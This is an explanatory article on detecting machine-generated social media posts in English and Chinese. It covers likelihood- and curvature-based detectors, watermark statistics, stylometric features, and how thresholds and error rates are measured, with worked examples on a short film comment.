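# Detecting Machine-Generated Social Media Text in English and Chinese

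## What a detector decides and how its errors are counted

Machine-generated text detection means judging from the text itself whether a language model or a person wrote it. On social media, the texts are posts, replies and comments, often only a sentence long. Platforms want to find automated accounts, and readers want to know whether they are arguing with a real person. These concerns predate ChatGPT. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, describe a model whose maker trained it on posts from 4chan's politics board and then released it onto the same board, where at its peak it produced roughly a tenth of a day's activity.

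A detector is any procedure that takes a text and returns a score for how likely the text is to be machine-generated. Someone must choose a cut-off to turn that score into a decision. Judging whether the decision is correct also requires an agreed definition of "machine-generated", which is harder to reach than it seems.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or, in Chinese, often one or a few characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text of *m* tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

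$$p(s_1,\dots,s_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a comment starts "that movie was so". A language model might give "good" a 20% chance of coming next, "boring" 4% and "mid" a tiny fraction of a percent. One unlikely word like "mid" doesn't prove that a person wrote the comment, but a text with many of them has high perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

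Several settings control the draw. A temperature above 1 raises the chance of drawing unlikely tokens, and a temperature below 1 lowers it. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, commonly 90% or 95%. Both methods discard the tail of the distribution, including "mid".

Even without trimming, models write more predictably than people do. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) took short stories by skilled writers and compared each author's next sentence with one that a model wrote from the same beginning. The same model then scored how surprising each sentence was. Across 28 models, the human sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, and for essays and news the ratio was around three. Models tend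 to find their own output less surprising, so Sui also used a measure designed to cancel this bias, and the gap remained for every model. *New Yorker* fiction is very different from social media comments, so the exact ratio may not apply to them.

The other source of recognisable prose is later training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) studied how this second stage affects style. They gave each model about the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's next words. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances...") at 5.3 times the human rate and the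 word "tapestry" at 155 times. The base versions of Llama 3 wrote much more like the human authors than the instruction-tuned versions did.

The evidence suggests that later training, or tuning, makes a model's text easier to distinguish from human writing, though text from base models differs too. With one simple kind of classifier, Reinhart and colleagues got accuracies of around 75% against base models and well over 90% against tuned ones. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model gave the best overall match to human English. But in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B still differed significantly from human writing on 20 of 24 features, against 22 for the tuned version.

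GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, and their overused words are a poor guide to their successors, but broader stylistic differences between machine and human text have lasted. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on five kinds of English, two of them from Reddit. The machine text had a more varied vocabulary and spread its word use more evenly. This is compatible with low perplexity, because a text can use many different words and still put each one where a model would predict it. A linear classifier with 14 style features was right more than 90% of the time for most generators, but only 79% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews from six models fell into separate clusters, so a detector built around one model's habits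 may not recognize text from another.

### What counts as machine-generated

Crothers and colleagues define machine-generated text as text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Taken literally, that includes a human-written comment that has been spell-checked. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue that the field has no consistent definition, and that most detectors in practice target the output of the most obvious prompts. A narrower definition is more useful for social media. It counts text as machine-generated if a language model produced the wording, but not if a model only corrected or translated human text.

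Every definition of machine-generated text covers a reply that a model wrote from start to finish, as when someone pastes a post into a chatbot, asks for a response and posts the output unchanged. When the ideas come from one source and the wording from another, the answer depends on which of the two the person asking cares about.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's own text. A request to "fix any mistakes" leaves a draft nearly intact, while "make it more descriptive" can replace most of the sentences and keep only the ideas. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount of editing as *S* = *QM*, where *Q* is the share of words that the editing touched and *M* is the average size of the change to those words. A light edit to half the words (0.5 × 0.2) and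 a complete rewrite of a tenth of them (0.1 × 1) both score 0.1. The formula does not settle whether the two results are equally machine-generated, and people will disagree about it.

Even light polishing by an LLM changes a text's style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), minimal edits to essays raised the use of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. Polished text still differs in style from fully generated text. Shan and colleagues found that style features separate polished text from generated text fairly well, but from untouched human text much less well. Other detectors instead confuse polished text with generated text. One version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, has a separate "polished" class because the two-way versions could not tell polished from generated.

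A detector's score on a single text can be close to arbitrary. Geng and Poibeau asked several models to polish the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, then scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses token probabilities. In one configuration, where a higher score means more machine-like, Turing's original scored 33%, GPT-4o's version 26% and DeepSeek-V3.2's version 64%. This is only one paragraph, and the models have surely seen it because it is famous, but a polished text scoring as more human than its human source is reason for caution.

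If a person writes a comment in Chinese and a model translates it into English, every English word comes from the model. By convention, the narrow definition excludes such comments because the author said what they meant to say, but detectors can still flag them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that when a model translated human reviews out of English and back, the commercial detector Pangram labelled a non-trivial share of them as fully AI. For Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages flagged 7.9% of machine translations from Russian and 7.7% of polished human passages. The paper treats whether to flag these passages as a policy decision, which seems right.

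The remaining case is a model's draft that a person has edited. The wording is still the model's if the person changed two words and is the person's if they rewrote every sentence, but there is no agreed point at which it stops being the model's. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) classify texts by both who created them and who edited them, which gives four classes instead of two. They separate the mixed cases because rules often treat them differently. Many rules allow students to polish their own essays with a model but forbid them to alter a model's essay to evade a detector. They also found that a text's logical organisation tends to survive editing, but they studied news, essays and other long texts, and a ten-word comment has hardly any logical organisation.

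A detector's measured accuracy also depends on where the line between human and AI text is drawn. Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram's maker, compared two definitions on one test set, readjusting the threshold for each. Pangram's accuracy was 80.7% when polished text counted as AI and 92.3% when it counted as human. Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy was 69.1% under the first definition and 90.6% under the second.

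### What makes social media text different

Much of this evidence comes from passages of a few hundred words, but a comment may have only six. A shorter text gives a detector less information. At its default threshold, the detector from *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* flagged 24.4% of human passages as machine-generated when they were cut to 50 words, compared with 7.6% at full length.

The vocabulary of social media is also unusual. People use slang that is newer than a model's training data, misspell words by accident and on purpose, and use emoji in place of sentences. These habits make human text harder for a model to predict, which helps a detector until someone asks the generator to write that way. But Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used certain obscenities at less than a hundredth of the human rate. Mentions, hashtags and links take up much of a short post and carry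 little information about who wrote the rest. They are also easy to copy. When Crothers and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few tweets from a Russian military intelligence operation, it produced similar tweets with hashtags and plausible-looking links.

A detector may also lack context. "This, but for trains" is a good reply to some post but close to nonsense alone. A detector that receives only the reply will assign it a low probability whoever wrote it. If a model generated the reply, it had the original post in its prompt and computed the probabilities of the same words given that post.

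Detectors use three kinds of signal. Token-probability methods measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Stylometric methods count stylistic features such as emojis, spelling errors or stop words (very common words like "the"). Learned representations are patterns that a neural network learns from texts labelled as human-written or machine-generated.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

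Whatever signal a detector uses, it outputs a score and flags text that scores at or above a threshold, so its errors depend on where the threshold is set. The table below uses invented figures for a detector that scores 100 human comments and 100 machine-generated ones between 0 and 1. The first two columns of counts show how many comments of each kind fall in each score band. The remaining columns show the results when the threshold is at the bottom of that row's band, so that the detector flags everything in the band and above.

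| Score | Human | Machine | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 50 | 50% | 1% | 98% | 0.66 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 80% | 10% | 89% | 0.84 | 85% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40 | 15 | 95% | 50% | 66% | 0.78 | 72.5% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 80 of the 100 machine-generated comments, so its true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is 80%. It also flags 10 of the 100 human comments, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are machine-generated, here 80 out of 90, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), which is 0.84. Accuracy is the share of all 200 comments that the detector classifies correctly.

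AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-generated comment scores higher than a randomly chosen human comment. In the table it is about 0.90, counting pairs in the same band as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A platform that suspends accounts would probably want the top row, where one person in a hundred is falsely accused, but accuracy there is more than ten points lower than at the 0.5 threshold. F1 is a worse guide because it ranks the cautious threshold (0.66) slightly below flagging every comment (0.67). Very different detectors can also have the same 85% accuracy, including one that wrongly flags 30 people and misses no machine text.

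The even split is a problem because real comment streams are rarely half machine-generated, and precision falls as the machine share falls. The content of the test set is also a problem. In the Kazakh data, 86% of human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of machine passages from the generators used in training. A classifier could do rather well on such a set by looking for digits, but it would learn little that helps it on other text.

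AUROC avoids the choice of threshold but can hide a detector's failure at the low FPRs that matter in practice. If two of the human comments in the table had scored above every machine-generated one, AUROC would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, but a moderator who tolerates a 1% FPR could no longer catch any machine text. Any threshold low enough to flag machine text would also flag those two human comments and exceed the 1% limit. On the four-class task of Li and colleagues, the detector DeTeCtive had an AUROC of 95.7% but caught none of the polished or fully generated texts at a 1% FPR.

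## Scores based on how predictable the words are

A zero-shot detector uses a language model, called the measurement model, to compute the probability of each token in a text, then combines those probabilities into one score with a fixed formula. Ideally, the measurement model would be the model that generated the text, but people running the detector seldom know which model that was, so they usually use a small open-weight model instead. The detector itself is not trained on labelled examples.

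### Likelihood, rank and entropy

The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood. If the measurement model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p_i$, based on the tokens before it, the score for *n* tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

The quantity $-\log p_i$ is the token's surprise, and perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprise. Low surprise points to a machine.

Rank uses only the order of the model's predictions. The most probable token has rank $r_i = 1$, the next has rank 2, and so on. A detector can average the ranks or their logarithms, and a low average again points to a machine. Entropy leaves out the actual token altogether. It is the average surprise to expect at a position, given the model's probabilities for every token *v* in its vocabulary:

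$$h_i=-\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

The table below shows illustrative scores for the words in the comment "that movie was so mid". The word "that" has no score because nothing comes before it. The last row replaces "mid" with "good".

| Token | Probability | Surprise | Rank | Log-rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 1% | 4.61 | 12 | 2.48 | 5.0 |
| was | 25% | 1.39 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
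| so | 5% | 3.00 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| mid | 0.05% | 7.60 | 200 | 5.30 | 4.0 |
| good (in place of "mid") | 20% | 1.61 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |

With "mid", mean surprise is 4.15 and perplexity is about 63. With "good", they fall to 2.65 and 14. Mean rank drops from 54 to 4.5 and mean log-rank from 2.29 to 0.97. On these four scores, this one word decides whether the comment looks human. Entropy stays at 4.0 either way, because the last word of a text affects no later prediction.

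The example also shows why log-rank tends to work better than plain rank. "Mid" accounts for 200 of the 217 points in the rank total, so the other words barely affect it. Taking logarithms reduces the share from "mid" to a little over half. Another variant, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), divides mean surprise by mean log-rank. The LRR is 1.8 with "mid" and 2.7 with "good", and a higher LRR suggests that a machine wrote the text.

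### DetectGPT compares a text with its own rewrites

Raw likelihood depends heavily on subject matter. For example, a person's birthday greeting is easier to predict than a model's essay on enzymes. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. The method assumes that a model's own output is near a local peak of the probability the model assigns, so almost any small change makes the text less probable. Human text is not near such a peak, so a small change may raise or lower its probability.

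The method has three steps. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word spans covering 15% of the words and fills them in again, and it does this about 100 times. The measurement model then computes the log-probability of the original $x$ and of each rewrite $\tilde{x}_j$. Finally, the detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original and divides by the rewrites' standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$:

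$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j)}{\tilde\sigma}$$

A large positive value means the text is at a local peak in log-probability. The numerator approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text, so researchers call this a curvature method.

Mitchell and colleagues tested it on texts about a paragraph long. Five models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, generated text by continuing the first 30 tokens of human passages. Each model also served as the measurement model for its own text. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

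| Score | News articles | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The stories come from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts with fiction, so they are very different from Reddit comments. Mitchell and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of machine text because that usually fitted their data, but the AUROC of 0.38 in the entropy row means that the opposite rule would have worked better on the stories. Entropy is not much use on a mixed stream of posts because the direction of the score changes between genres.

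These generators are now outdated, and the test made detection easier by using each one to score its own output. When Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three generators and three scoring models, DetectGPT was most accurate when the generator and scoring model were the same, and less accurate otherwise.

Short comments are also a problem because each rewrite changes so much of the text. Blanking two words barely changes a 200-word passage, but it removes two-fifths of "that movie was so mid". If T5 turns "so mid" into "so good", the log-probability rises by 6, which correctly suggests a person. If a person wrote "so good" and T5 turns it into "so boring", which has a probability of 4%, the log-probability falls by 1.6, which makes the comment look more like a machine's. Averaging over 100 rewrites adds little because a comment this short can be rewritten in only a few ways.

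### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

DetectGPT is also slow because it rewrites each text about 100 times and calculates probabilities separately for each rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) skips the rewriting. At each position, it compares the token in the text with all the tokens that could have gone there, which takes a single pass over the text.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, write out the version with two models. A reference model gives the probabilities $p_t(v)$ and a scoring model gives $q_t(v)$. The surprise to expect at position *t*, and its variance, are

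$$e_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log q_t(v),\qquad s_t^2=\sum_v p_t(v)\big(e_t+\log q_t(v)\big)^2$$

and the score is

$$d=\frac{\sum_t\big(e_t+\log q_t(x_t)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}}$$

The numerator is positive when the words are less surprising than the models' predictions imply. If one model plays both parts, $e_t$ is the entropy, so the table for "that movie was so mid" contains almost everything needed to calculate the score. The expected surprise is 5 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 16 and the actual surprise is 16.6. With a variance of 4 at each position, the score is (16 − 16.6)/4, or about −0.15. If the sentence ends with "good" instead of "mid", the score is (16 − 10.6)/4, or 1.35, which is much more machine-like.

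Binoculars makes a similar comparison by division, and it has its own remedy for what *DACTYL* (2025) calls the "capybara" problem. If a user asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will be full of words that rarely appear together. When a detector scores the answer without the request, the answer has high perplexity and looks human.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) therefore divides the text's perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. The two are closely related models, usually Falcon-7B as the observer, with probabilities $p_t$, and its instruction-tuned version as the performer, with probabilities $q_t$. Both quantities enter the ratio as logarithms:

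$$B=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\log q_t(x_t)}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log q_t(v)}$$

A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Once a text has introduced a capybara that is an astrophysicist, both models become less certain about what comes next, so the denominator rises along with the numerator. The correction is only partial, because the denominator can't account for the unexpected appearance of the word "capybara" itself. If the denominator for the film comment is 4.25, the ratio is 0.98 with "mid" and 0.62 with "good".

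### Why informal posts upset these scores

Slang and typos shift a text's score towards "human-written". "Mid" is common in comments on films, but a measurement model trained mostly on older or more formal text gives it a very low probability. The tokenizer often splits a typo into several fragments, each improbable.

Typos do little damage to detection in longer texts. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) reports results on RAID, a benchmark of human and machine text from several genres, including Reddit posts, with deliberately altered copies of the machine texts. At a 5% FPR, Binoculars caught 79% of the unaltered machine texts, 77% of those with added misspellings and 73% of those with scrambled upper and lower case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the rate to 42%. In a five-word comment, however, one misspelling affects a fifth of the words, a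 much larger share than in a long passage.

Stock phrases have the opposite effect. A language model can predict nearly every word of "happy birthday, hope you have a great day" even when a person wrote it, and these formulas treat such predictable wording as a sign of machine text. Dividing by the expected surprise does not correct this. If the measurement model gives each word a 60% chance and the expected surprise is 1.5, the actual surprise is 0.51 and the Binoculars ratio is 0.34, which is lower than for either version of the film comment.

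The choice of measurement model matters at least as much. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the same detectors with several pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on DetectRL, a benchmark that includes Yelp reviews. The AUROCs below are from DetectRL's multi-domain test, which has 3,975 pairs of human and machine texts.

| Measurement models | Mean log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
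|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.795 | 0.914 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.681 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.704 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.650 |

Binoculars performs well in some rows and poorly in others, although every row uses the same texts and formulas. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the 1B Llama does as well as the 8B one and much better than the larger Qwen model. With Qwen, the elaborate scores perform worse than plain likelihood. A reported accuracy for Binoculars therefore means little without the names of the two models used to compute it.

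Zhou and Zhan ran the most direct test on real posts. They took 3,000 posts about nine disasters, each at least eight words long, and prepared four versions of each: the original, a lightly proofread copy, a machine-written post based on a list of the original's facts, and the same machine-written post with slight emotion added. They tested Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a simple prompt asking a language model who wrote the post, using models from five families. Across fourteen combinations of method and family, AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. With thresholds set on posts about other disasters to give a 5% FPR, the best combination caught 3.6% of the machine posts, less than the 5% that flagging posts at random would catch.

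This complete failure has other possible causes besides informality and shortness. The generator was fine-tuned on real disaster posts, which makes its output harder to detect at any length. Many of the human posts also read like headlines, such as "82 killed as 7.2-magnitude earthquake hits Philippines". In 7% of the sets, the proofread human post and the machine post were identical, so no detector could tell them apart. The posts come from public datasets and cover disasters from 2012 to 2017, so the measurement models may have been trained on some of them. That would make the human posts look more predictable than new ones.

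### How surprise varies through a text

These scores all reduce a text to an average or a total. Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, also uses the order in which surprising and predictable words appear. It is based on the idea that people tend to write a run of predictable words and then something surprising, while models keep the level of surprise steadier. When 200 human essays were compared with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the human essays were more surprising on average and varied more in surprise.

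DivEye starts with the surprise $S_t$ of each token, then takes the change from one token to the next and the change in that change:

$$\Delta S_t=S_t-S_{t-1},\qquad \Delta^2S_t=\Delta S_t-\Delta S_{t-1}$$

It summarises these sequences in nine numbers: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the surprises; the mean and variance of $\Delta S_t$; and the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of $\Delta^2S_t$. Computing these numbers requires no training, but the set of decision trees that turns them into a score is trained on labelled human and machine texts.

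On the broadest test in MAGE, a benchmark with many genres and more than 27 generators, DivEye had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for Binoculars and 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT. The comparison somewhat favors DivEye, because it had trained on other texts from MAGE and because all three used GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to measure predictability. With Llama 3.1 8B instead, DivEye reached 0.91 and Binoculars 0.77. The better evidence for the idea comes from DivEye's own features. The four that ignore word order reached 0.82 by themselves, and adding the other five raised this to 0.88.

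The mean of $\Delta S_t$, one of the nine features, equals the last token's surprise minus the first token's, divided by the number of steps, because rises and falls cancel when added up. It therefore doesn't measure the typical size of the shifts in surprise, as Basani and Chen describe it. The mean is close to zero in a long text, while in a comment it mostly depends on whether the writer ended on an unusual word.

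The rest of the features also need longer texts. "That movie was so mid" has four scored tokens, which give three values of $\Delta S_t$ and two of $\Delta^2S_t$. DivEye sorts the $\Delta^2S_t$ values into 20 bins to compute their entropy, and two values are too few to estimate it well. When Basani and Chen cut the MAGE texts to 10 tokens, AUROC fell to 0.62, compared with 0.88 at 256 tokens.

Some of the test material comes from social sites. On arguments from Reddit's Change My View forum, where posts tend to be long, AUROC was 0.97. On Yelp reviews written by five commercial models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.98 or more on essays by the same models. The tests also covered question-and-answer text in English and Chinese, using a different GPT-2 model for each language, and F1 was high in both. None of the tests measured performance on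 short comments separately.

### Restoring the missing prompt

A detector usually lacks the prompt behind a chatbot's reply. Bao and colleagues try to make up for this with EchoPrompt, which puts a general-purpose preface $c$ before every text. The preface tells the measurement model that it is a helpful assistant and that the following text is its own response to a user's request. EchoPrompt then compares an instruction-tuned model that has the preface with the base version of the same model, which does not:

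$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\Big[\log P_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})-\log P_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

A common phrase is probable under both models, so most of its effect cancels out. This should leave the extra probability that a text gets from sounding like an assistant's answer.

The preface has a small effect. With the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the average log-probability of machine text by 0.039 per token and lowered that of human text by 0.038. By comparison, replacing "good" with "mid" changes one token's log-probability by 6. Much of that change cancels in the subtraction, but a detector still needs many tokens to detect such a small average difference.

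With Llama 3 8B, EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.956 over five test sets from DetectRL, RAID and a third benchmark called RealDet, compared with 0.901 for Binoculars. The preface does not account for all of this gain, because IRM, an earlier method that also compares a tuned model with its base version, reached 0.949. The two differ more at a 1% FPR, where EchoPrompt caught 82% of machine texts on average and IRM caught 73%. On RAID, the figures were 71% and 62%.

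Like the older scores, EchoPrompt does worse on short texts and with the wrong measurement model. Using Llama models, its AUROC was 0.758 for texts of 1 to 40 words, the range that includes nearly every comment, compared with 0.931 for 81 to 120 words and 0.989 for 321 to 360. Replacing Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5 3B cut AUROC on the multi-domain test from 0.988 to 0.760. AUROC was 0.825 on text from a group of generators, mostly older ones such as GPT-2, that were not working as chat assistants. This would make sense if the method detects an assistant's style of writing.

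A platform knows which post a reply answers, so it could put that post in front of the reply before computing the probabilities, rather than relying only on a general-purpose preface. EchoPrompt does not do this, though it seems the obvious next step for social media.

### Giving the text a matching title

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, make the added context fit each text. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, first writes a title for the text. The same model then computes the probability of every token twice, once with the title in front and once without it. The drop in surprise at token *i* is

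$$S_i=\log p(x_i\mid\text{title},x_{<i})-\log p(x_i\mid\text{no title},x_{<i})$$

The method also measures how well the text predicts the title, and how much attention weight the model places on the title as it processes each part of the text. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns from labelled examples how these measurements differ between human and machine-generated text. The hypothesis is that a model's text tends to expand on a short instruction, and that this structure remains after rewording.

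The main test used news, stories and Wikipedia text that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Haiku had rewritten, polished or expanded. The method's F1 averaged 94.0% and its AUROC 0.962, compared with 72.8% and 0.682 for Binoculars. On Yelp reviews, the study's closest text to social media, its F1 was 96.3%, compared with 75.6% for Binoculars. The study also covers Chinese legal text but has no separate test on posts or comments.

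The control experiments suggest that the title matters less than the method's name implies. When Hao and colleagues replaced the matching title with random words, average F1 fell only from 94.0% to 90.8%, still far above Binoculars. Most of the advantage over Binoculars must therefore come from something else. Training is an obvious candidate, since the random forest was trained on texts like those in the test and Binoculars was not. When the forest was trained only on academic writing and tested on 20 other kinds of text, its average F1 was 80.2%.

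The method seems unlikely to transfer to short comments, because the natural title for a comment like "that movie was so mid" is more or less the comment itself. It also takes 2.9 seconds per text on the researchers' hardware, which would add up to a lot of computation for a platform with millions of comments a day.

### When people edit the machine's text

A few human words can distort a score that averages over tokens, because one very surprising word can outweigh many predictable ones. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) study how much editing a detector can withstand. In their model, each token has a fixed chance of coming from an editor, who may choose it in any way, and otherwise comes from the machine.

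They prove a sharp limit on detecting machine text when an editor controls some of the tokens. Suppose a human writer gives every possible token at least 80% of the probability that the machine gives it. An editor who controls 20% of the tokens can then choose them so that the result has exactly that writer's distribution, and no detector can tell the two apart, however long the text is. If the editor controls too few tokens to match any human writer, a test exists whose errors shrink towards zero as the text grows. The proof treats both people and models as processes that look back over a fixed number of tokens, and nobody knows where the limit lies for real writers.

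Their practical remedy is clipping, which caps how much any one token can count. With a cap of 5 on surprise, "mid" counts as 5 instead of 7.6. To test this, they had three open-weight models write continuations of about 220 tokens for news articles, Wikipedia passages and Reddit stories, then replaced parts of the output with human text. At a 5% FPR, Binoculars caught 92.0% of the untouched machine texts. With 20% of the text replaced at random places, it caught 58.8%, and clipping raised that to 85.7%. Plain rank fell from 70.7% to 0.1%, as expected of a score that a single rare word can dominate. Clipping recovered only about 21 points.

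Clipping helped much less against changes that resemble informal writing. On RAID, it improved Binoculars by 0.4 points for altered capitals and 0.3 for alternative spellings. Those results are for whole documents and don't separate out Reddit posts. On short comments, clipping could even do harm, because it limits the influence of a human author's odd words as well as an editor's. The surprise of "mid" is the best evidence that a person wrote the film comment, and the cap of 5 lowers the comment's Binoculars ratio from 0.98 to 0.82, closer to the machine side.

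### Watermarks

Mitchell and colleagues remark that a model that imitates people imperfectly in effect watermarks its own text. A true watermark is a signature that the generator's operator adds deliberately. In a common scheme, before drawing each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark a share γ of the vocabulary, then makes the marked tokens slightly more probable. The marking changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the procedure and count the marked tokens in a text.

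Someone who writes without the key will hit marked tokens about a share γ of the time, by chance. If a text of *T* tokens contains *g* marked ones, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $\gamma T$ is the number of marked tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count. If γ is 0.5 and 70% of tokens are marked on average, a 25-token text has 17.5 marked tokens, compared with 12.5 expected by chance, so z = 5/2.5 = 2.0. For a 200-token text, z = (140 − 100)/7.07, or about 5.7. Under the normal approximation, a human text reaches 2.0 about once in 44 times and 5.7 less than once in 100 million.

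With these settings z averages $0.4\sqrt{T}$, so a six-token comment scores about 1 on average, well below the 2.33 needed for a 1% FPR. The average reaches 2.33 at 34 tokens, but about half of the watermarked comments of that length would still fall short because the number of marked tokens varies. Stock phrases also make it harder to mark 70% of the tokens. After "happy birthday to", the next word is almost certainly "you", and the software cannot choose another word without spoiling the sentence.

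A watermark needs the cooperation of the company behind the model, because only the software that picks the tokens can bias the choice. The company has to add the watermark and then either share the key or check texts for other people. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and people who run fake accounts have good reason to do so. Basani and Chen rule out watermarks for adversarial settings on these grounds, and Zhou and Zhan add that editing or paraphrasing may weaken the watermark. A high z is strong evidence that a particular generator wrote a text, but a low z could mean that a person wrote it, that a different model did, or that the same model wrote a comment too short for the watermark to be detected.

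## Features of style in English posts and what readers notice

Stylometric detectors turn a post into a list of countable features, such as the number of hashtags, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which values are typical of machine-generated text. Counting these features doesn't require a secret key, as checking for a watermark does, or a language model, as measuring perplexity does. Human readers also look at style when they accuse someone online of posting a chatbot's output, but the signs they pick are often unreliable.

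### From counts to a score

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compares human and machine replies on social media using about twenty features. The table gives seven of them for the film comment from the previous section and for an invented reply in a chatbot's style. The word-based features leave out the hashtag.

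| Feature | "that movie was so mid" | "Absolutely loved the cinematography, though the pacing felt slightly uneven! #MovieNight" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 10 |
| Average word length | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Hashtags | 0 | 1 |
| Capital letters | 0 | 3 |
| Commas plus one | 1 | 2 |
| Type-token ratio | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Word entropy (bits) | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It drops to 0.9 in the second reply because "the" appears twice. The number of commas plus one is a rough estimate of the number of clauses. Word entropy is $-\sum f\log_2 f$, where *f* is each word's share of the text. Pagan and colleagues use it as a stand-in for perplexity, but it involves no language model. In a text without repeated words it equals the logarithm of the word count, so for one-sentence replies it mostly measures length.

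Their list also includes sentiment and toxicity. The toxicity score comes from a neural network that detects abusive language, so it is harder to check by hand than a hashtag count.

A random forest turns these numbers into a score using decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests. One tree might check whether the average word length is above 5 and, if it is, whether the reply has a hashtag. During training, the software chooses each test to separate the labelled human and machine texts as well as possible. It builds a hundred or more trees, each from a different random sample of the texts and with a random choice of features available for each test, and averages their outputs. Simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. They can't learn that a hashtag is suspicious only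 when the average word is long unless someone adds that combination as a feature.

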